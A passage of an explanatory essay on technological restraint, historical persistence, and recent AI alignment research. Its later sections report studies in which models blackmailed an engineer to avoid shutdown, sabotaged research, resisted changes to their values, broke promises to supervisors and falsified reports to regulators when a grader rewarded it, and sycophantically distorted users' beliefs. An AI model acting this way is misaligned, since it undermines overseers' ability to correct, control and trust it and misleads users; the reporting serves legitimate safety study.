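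Convergence also requires civilisation to continue. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but his judgement made a nuclear war less likely, and such a war could have set technology back by centuries.

### When competition makes a technology hard to refuse

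Knowing how to build a machine doesn't force anyone to build it, but competition can. This is the argument of military–economic adaptationism, a more careful version of determinism. A society that turns down a technology that would make it richer or stronger risks losing to one that uses it. Over time, the societies that remain are mostly those that adopted the technology or copied it out of fear, which is much how farming spread.

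The theory applies mainly to large areas and long periods. Someone who studies one town for ten years may rightly conclude that people argue about a technology and freely change their minds, even if nearly every society on the continent ends up with guns over five centuries.

The pressure should also be weaker where there is less competition. In 1635, Japan's rulers forbade the country's feudal lords to build large warships. The government feared its own lords more than any foreign navy, and it kept the ban until 1853, the year American warships sailed into Edo Bay. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad analyzed two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among many states than when a few states hold most of it.

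Barnett and colleagues also rely on competition when they discuss technologies that people have resisted. Here they claim that refusal fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages and nothing else does the job nearly as well. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

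Drago complains that narrowing the claim lets its defenders dismiss any technology that people refused as unimportant. That is a fair warning against judging a technology's importance after people have refused it. But the narrower claim can be tested by first estimating a technology's advantage and then checking whether people held back.

### Technologies that people have held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may affect the world, has begun to do this. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The group has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists ozone-depleting chemicals as a plausible case the group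 has not yet investigated. The table adds human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues discuss.

| Technology | What people gave up | Who held back | Incentive for those deciding | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | About €1.8 billion a year | Voters, in two referendums | Moderate, since Italy could import electricity | Since 1987, though now weakening |
| Nuclear power in Germany | About $3.4 billion a year and 1,100 lives a year, from closing half the plants | The government, after mass protests | Moderate | Decision in 2011, last plants closed in 2023 |
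| New nuclear power in the United States | About $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives a year | Regulators and local protesters | Moderate | About 35 years with almost no new reactors |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap refrigerants and spray propellants | Nearly all governments, by treaty | Moderate, then weak as substitutes improved | Since 1987, with some cheating |
| Human cloning | Little so far | Scientists and national governments | Weak, since any advantage would take decades | About 30 years |
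| Solar geoengineering | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and campaigners | Weak so far | Since the 1970s |
| Covid vaccine trials with deliberate infection | A month or more of earlier vaccination | Ethics boards and drug companies | Huge for society, unclear for companies | Until after the first vaccines were in use |

The American case involved many small decisions. Protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because of stricter and constantly changing safety rules. AI Impacts can't tell whether anyone meant the rules to stop construction, so Americans may have changed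 the course of nuclear power without deliberately steering it.

The $16 billion is an estimate of what the country would save each year if nuclear power, under better rules, replaced coal as the source of a fifth of its electricity. That is about 4% of what Americans spent on electricity. The deaths are those that air pollution from the coal would cause. Both figures would be much smaller if nuclear power replaced natural gas instead.

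Italy closed its four reactors by 1990, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. But the country kept using nuclear power by buying large amounts of nuclear-generated electricity from its neighbours. According to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), the Senate voted 81–51 in September for a law that prepares for a new generation of reactors. The waste from the old reactors still has no permanent storage site, and the law doesn't authorise construction, so the refusal has now lasted 39 years. That is long enough to shape a generation's energy supply, but very short compared with the long-run future.

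Governments coordinated best on protecting the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to stop using CFCs. Manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, so giving up CFCs required little sacrifice. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Cheating was possible, but anyone with the right instruments could detect it by measuring the air.

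Human cloning has been plausible since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries banned it, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it by 84 votes to 34. Barnett and colleagues accept that this restraint looks like a real counterexample, but argue that a cloned child would take decades to grow up and give anyone an advantage. Thirty years of restraint is therefore weak evidence about a technology that could give an advantage within months.

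Restraint on geoengineering hasn't been seriously tested either. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent far more than that in damage, but most of the damage is still to come. Resistance to the research came mainly from climate scientists and campaigners. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes how few people it took to hold the research back. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

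The vaccine trials are the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues, because the benefit was enormous and would have arrived within weeks. AI Impacts' estimates of the lives at stake range from many thousands to a million. Ethics boards had a strong reason to be cautious, since people would blame them for a volunteer's death but not for deaths caused by delay. But a company that ran such a trial might have earned little extra, because buyers wanted the vaccines just as much two months later. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

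The cases therefore mostly fit the narrower claim. People held back when they had substitutes, or when the gains were distant or would have gone to someone else.

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a fairer test, since nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But only nine countries have them today, while President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Many others have the technical ability to build them, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Alliances explain some of this restraint. Germany and Japan, for example, rely on American weapons for protection, so they are under less pressure to build their own. States can evidently reduce the competitive pressure that makes a technology hard to refuse. This kind of restraint would help less with an AI that could take over the world,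 because a single developer would be enough to cause the disaster.

Redirecting a technology may be easier than refusing it. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete with coal, and costs fell as manufacturers gained experience. The opposite happened with nuclear power, where building fewer plants meant less experience, which kept costs high and discouraged further construction. In both cases, early decisions affected which technology was cheap later. Drago hopes to do something similar with AI by developing tools that make workers more productive before other companies develop systems that replace them.

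Barnett and colleagues allow that people can hasten or delay a technology, so they could accept most of this. But a ten-year delay could still matter for the long-run future, because it might change who governs when superhuman AI arrives, and those people might be able to lock in their values. So even if people have little control over which technologies are eventually built, their influence on the long-run future depends heavily on whether early conditions last.

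### Hatred that lasted six centuries

Economists have looked for lasting effects by comparing places. When the Black Death struck in 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth checked whether these attacks predicted modern ones in 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the early twentieth century.

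In 1920s Germany, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in towns where people had attacked Jews during the plague. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was about 1.5 times as high in these towns. They also sent more letters to *Der Stürmer*, an anti-Semitic newspaper, and deported a larger proportion of their Jews. The link is especially surprising because most German towns expelled their Jews in the later Middle Ages and had few or none for centuries. It was weaker in towns with a lot of long-distance trade or immigration.

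If the finding is right, local attitudes can survive for nearly 600 years without any institution designed to preserve them. But Voigtländer and Voth treat the plague-era murders as a sign of how anti-Semitic a town already was, so the finding doesn't show that a different decision in 1349 would have changed the vote in 1928. The murderers also weren't steering the future in the sense that matters here, since they had no idea there would be a vote.

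Many results of this kind may be statistical accidents. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly points out that neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so two unrelated things that both vary from east to west will seem connected. Standard methods exaggerate the evidence if they count each place as independent. If, to take invented numbers, 325 towns behaved like 40 independent regions, the true margin of error would be √(325/40), or about 2.9, times as large as it appears. A result that looked overwhelming, at four standard errors from zero, would shrink to about 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

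Kelly tested this with 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced each study's historical explanatory variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern data better than the historical variable had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied simple corrections for regional trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

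A result that loses statistical significance could still be true, and some studies are more robust than others. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, also compared towns with others nearby, which reduces the influence of broad regional differences. But Kelly's work is a good reason not to judge how much persists by the number of published persistence studies.

### How long constitutions and states survive

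Constitutions are a more direct test, because the people who write them usually mean them to last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, covers national constitutions since 1789. Half last no more than about 19 years, and about 19% reach 50 years. If the risk of failure were the same every year, about 16% would last that long, so older constitutions seem only slightly safer than young ones.

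The American constitution, in force since 1789, is an exception. If every constitution faced the same constant risk of ending, only about one in 5,700 would last 237 years, and the data set contains fewer than a thousand. Some constitutions must therefore face a much lower risk than others. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, include more of society and go into more detail. The finding about amendment complicates the idea of a lasting choice, because a constitution may survive precisely because later people can change what its drafters decided, as Americans did when they abolished slavery.

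States usually last longer, though not nearly long enough to affect the long-run future directly. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, with a risk of collapse that didn't depend on their age. At that rate, about 1% would last a thousand years. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity requires a yearly risk that keeps falling, and neither study found that pattern.

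The effects of a choice can outlast the state that made it. The Roman Empire adopted Christianity in the fourth century, and the religion has more than two billion followers today. But Christians have disagreed violently about what their faith requires, so the emperors' success in spreading it gave them little control over what later Christians did.

### The Albigensian Crusade

Some rulers have tried to make a choice last by destroying the alternative. In 1208, Pope Innocent III called a crusade against the Cathars, Christians in southern France who rejected the authority of the Church and believed an evil power had created the material world. The next year, crusaders captured Béziers and massacred its people, Catholics included. The war ended in 1229 with the French crown in control of much of the region. Inquisitors then spent decades questioning villagers and punishing believers. The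 last known Cathar preacher in the area, Guillaume Bélibaste, died at the stake in 1321.

Innocent got one thing he wanted, the end of Catharism, and in seven centuries nobody has revived it on any scale. Unlike the townspeople of 1349, he foresaw and intended the effect. The crusade is therefore one of the stronger historical examples of steering, and it also shows that steering can be monstrous.

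His larger aim was a region loyal to Rome, but that loyalty didn't last. Parts of southern France became strongholds of Protestantism in the sixteenth century, so destroying one rival faith evidently did little to prevent the next. The crusade's effect is also hard to judge, because Catharism might have faded without it. Some historians even doubt that the Cathars ever had an organised church, and think that inquisitors imposed the idea on a looser set of local beliefs.

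### The cases that nobody sees

AI Impacts looked for and found technologies that people had resisted. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody has counted the times people gave in to temptation. The evidence for determinism has the opposite bias. Lists of simultaneous discoveries, such as two inventors filing for the same patent, make invention look more reliable than it is because there is no record of the things everyone failed to think of.

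Records also survive unevenly. *No True Scotland*, an essay on which past societies count as evidence about technology, describes wooden towers that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were 400 to 700 feet tall, far taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. People who built in stone left much more for archaeologists to find. The essay also warns against circular definitions. If only societies with cities, writing and armies count as civilisations, then all civilisations will seem to have converged on those features because the definition requires them.

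The essay's remedy is to include unusual societies unless there is a good reason to leave them out. That reduces the bias, but it doesn't make every case equally relevant. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom the essay quotes, thought that technology followed a more predictable path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome, because profit guided its use. AI companies are much more like nineteenth-century factories than like Aztec toymakers, so the determinists have the more relevant evidence on this point.

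Studies of persistence have a similar problem. Suppose a thousand rulers each tried to establish a permanent faith or law, and each had a 1% chance of making it last 500 years. About ten would succeed, and a historian looking for lasting effects would write about those ten. Journals are also more likely to publish a study that finds a link across six centuries than one that finds none. The data on constitutions are more trustworthy because Elkins and his co-authors counted the failures too, and they are the least encouraging data for anyone hoping to make a choice last.

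### How far these cases apply to superhuman AI

History is a better guide to whether people can limit AI than to what would happen once superhuman AI exists. Until then, people will decide whether to build it, under the same kinds of pressure from rivals, voters and regulators that shaped nuclear power.

AI looks harder to restrain than nuclear power or geoengineering in several ways. Giving up nuclear power cost Italy a few billion euros a year, and it could still buy nuclear electricity from other countries. A country that gave up AI might fall far behind in almost every industry at once. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A reactor is also hard to hide, whereas inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. A taboo like the one on geoengineering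 would also come late, because AI already has a large community of researchers with careers to protect.

The cases also give some reasons for hope. Social norms stopped drug companies from doing something that might have saved many thousands of lives, and executives who build dangerous AI could come to seem as villainous as ones who infect people without permission. If the most powerful AI systems keep needing huge, easily tracked facilities, the lessons from nuclear power will apply more directly. Disasters can also change policy quickly. Within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors. The Japanese government has linked one death to radiation from the accident. But people already feared nuclear accidents, and Germany's decision may well have been a mistake.

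The evidence about persistence applies less well to a future with superhuman AI. Constitutions and empires failed partly for reasons that AI might remove, such as the deaths of rulers and the disloyalty of soldiers. A half-life of 19 years would then be a poor guide to how long AI-run institutions last. Yet founders have often underestimated how their creations would fail, and history is the only evidence of what happens to institutions that people designed to last. It is probably safest to treat the old failure rates as a starting point and to require specific evidence for each cause of failure that AI is supposed to remove.

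### How beliefs about past technology shape AI forecasts

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often disagree less about the technology than about how technology has changed over time. The paper divides forecasters into transformationalists, who expect AGI to arrive and have profound effects, and sceptics, who don't. Some transformationalists are certain of this, while others think it only likely. Some sceptics expect slower growth, while others think nobody can usefully predict so far ahead.

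Each side has to decide whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far back to look for trends, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. In Fisher and Severini's account, innovation speeds up if new ideas come faster than the bottlenecks that hold progress up, but if bottlenecks come faster, each advance takes more effort than the one before.

Past data often can't show whether a technology's growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, which is too small to notice in most data, and grows to 50% at half the ceiling. The curves look clearly different only after much of the growth is over.

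Confident forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated growth. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production to human thought, and predicted that its progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a leading critic of forecasts like Adams's, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

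Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof because they need to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history has stable long-run patterns and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This overstates what they need to show. Someone can test AI systems, see how fast they improve and conclude that AI will surpass people, without any theory of progress since the Stone Age. Even if progress were steady rather than exponential, AI could still surpass people, only later. Historical assumptions matter more to forecasts of how people will respond and whether anyone could stop developing AI.

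Those forecasts can help bring about what they predict. If each of five companies believes that the other four will build superhuman AI regardless, each has a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Drago suspects that Mechanize, whose essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job, has a practical interest in spreading this belief because it is trying to recruit scarce engineers.

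A company can be right that its rivals won't stop, even if it has an interest in saying so. But if companies race mainly because they expect their rivals to, a verifiable agreement might change those expectations, though it couldn't change the order in which inventions become possible.

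## What experiments, usage data and expert surveys show so far

AI developers can train the systems that might one day apply constitutions, an option that the writers of past constitutions didn't have with officials. In 2026, several teams tested how far the effects of such training extend beyond the training examples.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas in which an AI could protect itself or its goals by acting unethically. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this in its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

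It helped surprisingly little to train the model on thousands of transcripts in which an AI faced dilemmas like those in the tests and resisted the temptation. Training worked much better when the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons. In the most efficient training material, which was quite unlike the tests, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI answered in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

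| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

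The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than a model with no extra training.

Because a model can pass a test by learning the test itself, Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best there too. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

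The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to target the test scenarios. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller Claude model the benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning. One explanation is that Claude had treated the test as the start of a drama and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

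OpenAI has also found that training a model to behave well in some situations can improve its behavior in others. It used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects. The resulting model did better on over 80% of more than 50 independent tests than a model trained with the same amount of computing power.

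People can still change what a model does in situations that weren't in its training. But testers had to invent those situations and judge the results, which will be harder when the system understands them better than the testers do. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models become more capable. They also don't think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

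Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging about Anthropic's training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which came from a search for the training methods that generalized best and included several that didn't generalize well. Kutasov and colleagues found that even models trained with the better methods gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Some models have also resisted changes to their values, as Astral Codex Ten's *Claude Fights Back* describes.

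Checking the results is getting harder too. Testers often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model that has the same aims as its developers and a model that optimises only for a high score behave identically as long as good behaviour scores well. Asking a model which kind it is isn't enough to find out, because one that optimises for a high score can guess which answer the testers want.

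Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished serving developers from seeking a high score by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite, while a second learned the reverse. A model that serves its developers should follow the leaders in both cases, whereas one that seeks a high score should follow the grader.

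Most comparisons involved trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice was ethically better. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little between versions, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

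In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from later in training was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a sense it was easier to steer, but only for whoever controlled the grader, and the direction depended on what the model predicted would score well. The effect of its beliefs about the grader also grew during training in a test where it could falsify reports to regulators. People can influence such a model as long as they supply the reward, but a superhuman AI might escape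 that kind of influence.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users sometimes seemed to prefer the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained them. That training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

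The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions had no safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a December attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, perhaps because Olmo doesn't seek reward. But the method also took a lot of adjustment to work on other models, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result could mean the model hadn't absorbed the invented documents. Their finding shows that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader more closely, but how often this happens is still unknown.

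### Why some traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning spreads whatever scores well, much as natural selection spreads whatever helps an animal reproduce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. It starts from a model that has learned by imitating example answers, and measures how common a behaviour already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Each batch of training then changes the behaviour's weight by

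Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations better than the alternatives, Ā equals g(1 − π), and the change is proportional to gπ(1 − π).

A rare behaviour spreads slowly at first because training seldom has a chance to reward it. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long as one that starts at 1%. A behaviour that never appears can't spread. Beam's developers compared predictions with results across 318 training runs and found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted behaviour better than starting frequency alone.

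This gives developers some influence over the outcome, because if they make good conduct common before reinforcement learning begins, a worse habit that scores equally well may never become established. That fits the finding that the benefit of stories and documents survived later training. But if a bad habit consistently scores better, starting with good conduct only delays it, so developers still need rewards that favour the conduct they want.

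Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which parts of training make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model practises 100 kinds of task equally often, and each has its own useful trick. Training can reward each trick in only 1% of the practice, but on every task it can reward working out what the grader rewards.

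*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a deliberately simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability can be offset by making the training roughly ten times as varied.

The prediction can be true even though more varied safety training improved behaviour in Anthropic's experiments. Variety favours any strategy that works across all the training tasks, and sincere good values could be one. If the grader always rewards what developers intend, a model with good values scores as well as a reward-seeking one. Which of them spreads may then depend on which was more common when reinforcement learning began. If a model can exploit the grader's mistakes, the reward-seeking model has the advantage.

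### AI systems that train other AI systems

AI systems have started to design this kind of training themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in another model, including deception, flattery and compliance with tricks that get around safety rules. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and tried them in training sessions of about half an hour. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

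The team also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same problems. The best AI methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. People still decided which faults to correct and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues chose faults that standard tests could measure, partly because human judges might miss an AI's mistakes on tasks that are harder to check.

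Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but that he is still very worried about future ones. The experiments since then are consistent with both judgements. They cover models that people can still test, retrain and replace. A superhuman system might recognise the tests or be able to prevent the retraining.

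Most of the experiments also followed a model through only part of a single training run, which is too short to show whether its values would persist through repeated handovers from one generation of AI to the next. Researchers could begin to study this by having AI systems train a series of successors and measuring how far the values drift.

### When models and users repeat each other's beliefs

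Talking to AI also changes people's minds. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this creates a feedback loop, in which models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users, whose later writing is used to train the next models. If users treat the repetition as new evidence, they become more confident without having learned anything.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person is 62% confident of a claim and a model has learned the same view from people like her. Each time she asks, she counts the model's answer as new evidence half as strong as the view it expresses, and the next model learns from her strengthened belief. After five rounds she is 98% confident, although nobody has gathered any new evidence about the claim. If the claim is false, it will now take much stronger evidence to change her mind.

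Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations where language models played the people, and the feedback made the group's beliefs less diverse. Such simulations can show that the mechanism works under their assumptions, but not how strongly real people would react, because simulated users don't have jobs, friends or unpleasant experiences that contradict the chatbot.

The team then analysed conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million user chats with a free public chatbot in 2023 and 2024. The diversity of ideas in these conversations dropped suddenly after new versions of the underlying GPT models came out, and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. The timing makes a slow cultural trend an unlikely explanation.

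The data are still weak evidence of cause and effect. A new version might attract different users, or existing users might bring it different tasks. If a model became better at programming, people could ask more programming questions without changing their beliefs. The data also cover only part of the loop. To observe all of it, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years, measure their beliefs outside the chat, and trace how their writing affected later models.

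A laboratory study offers better causal evidence for a much smaller feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The first participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time, and an AI trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with that AI, their rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. Similar interactions between people had less effect.

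This experiment shows that an AI can amplify a small human bias and pass it on to other people. It doesn't replicate the study of real conversations, because judging faces for an hour differs greatly from forming political or moral beliefs over years. Whether such a loop could last for centuries depends on what else changes people's minds. A superhuman AI might discover facts that break the loop, or it might persuade people so effectively that nothing else could change their minds, but nobody has tested either possibility.

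### How often users hand over their judgement

People can also lose influence by letting an AI decide what they believe, value or do. The largest study of this is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated system to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without reading them individually.

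The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to form a false picture of reality, make a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that strangers are persecuting him, declare someone's partner "toxic" after hearing one side of an argument, or write an emotional message that the user sends word for word.

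| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the first kind every day. Milder cases were much more common, with each kind occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were highest in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

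Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when the conversation showed signs that the user had acted on Claude's value judgement or advice, and some users wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reward some of the behaviour that makes people less able to judge for themselves.

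Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell why. Models may have changed, people may have started to trust Claude with more personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

The study measures the potential for harm much better than harm itself, because chat logs seldom record what people did afterwards. It also has no comparison group. Friends tell people to leave their partners too, and some of these users might have formed worse beliefs without Claude. The study covers only one company's chatbot, at a time when people could still manage perfectly well without its advice.

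Everyday delegation may matter more for human influence. A manager who lets an AI choose suppliers may be satisfied and understand accurately what it is doing, so her conversation wouldn't count as disempowering. According to Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% during the first eight months of 2025. By November, usage had shifted partly back towards people working through tasks with Claude. One year of data doesn't support a confident forecast that people will delegate everything.

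Delegation is easier to reverse if people keep their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the result is an early sign that people may get worse at a job they delegate to AI, even if they keep the authority to take it back.

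Developers can use these studies to notice harmful habits while there is time to change the products. The studies provide little evidence about whether whole societies will lose control, because that depends on companies, armies and governments as well as on individual users. A society could also have very few distorted conversations and still depend on AI for every important decision.

### What AI researchers expect about control

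*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group of respondents estimated the probability that an inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to about 19%.

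Other respondents answered a version of the question that covered any AI advances and didn't mention control, and their median was 5%. An event can't be more likely to happen from one specific cause than from any cause, so the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to receive each question. The gap is a reason not to read much into the exact figure of 10%.

The wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 69 years later, in 2116.

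About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also three years old, and AI has improved a lot since then.

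People with good forecasting records have been much less worried than AI experts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, spent months discussing threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

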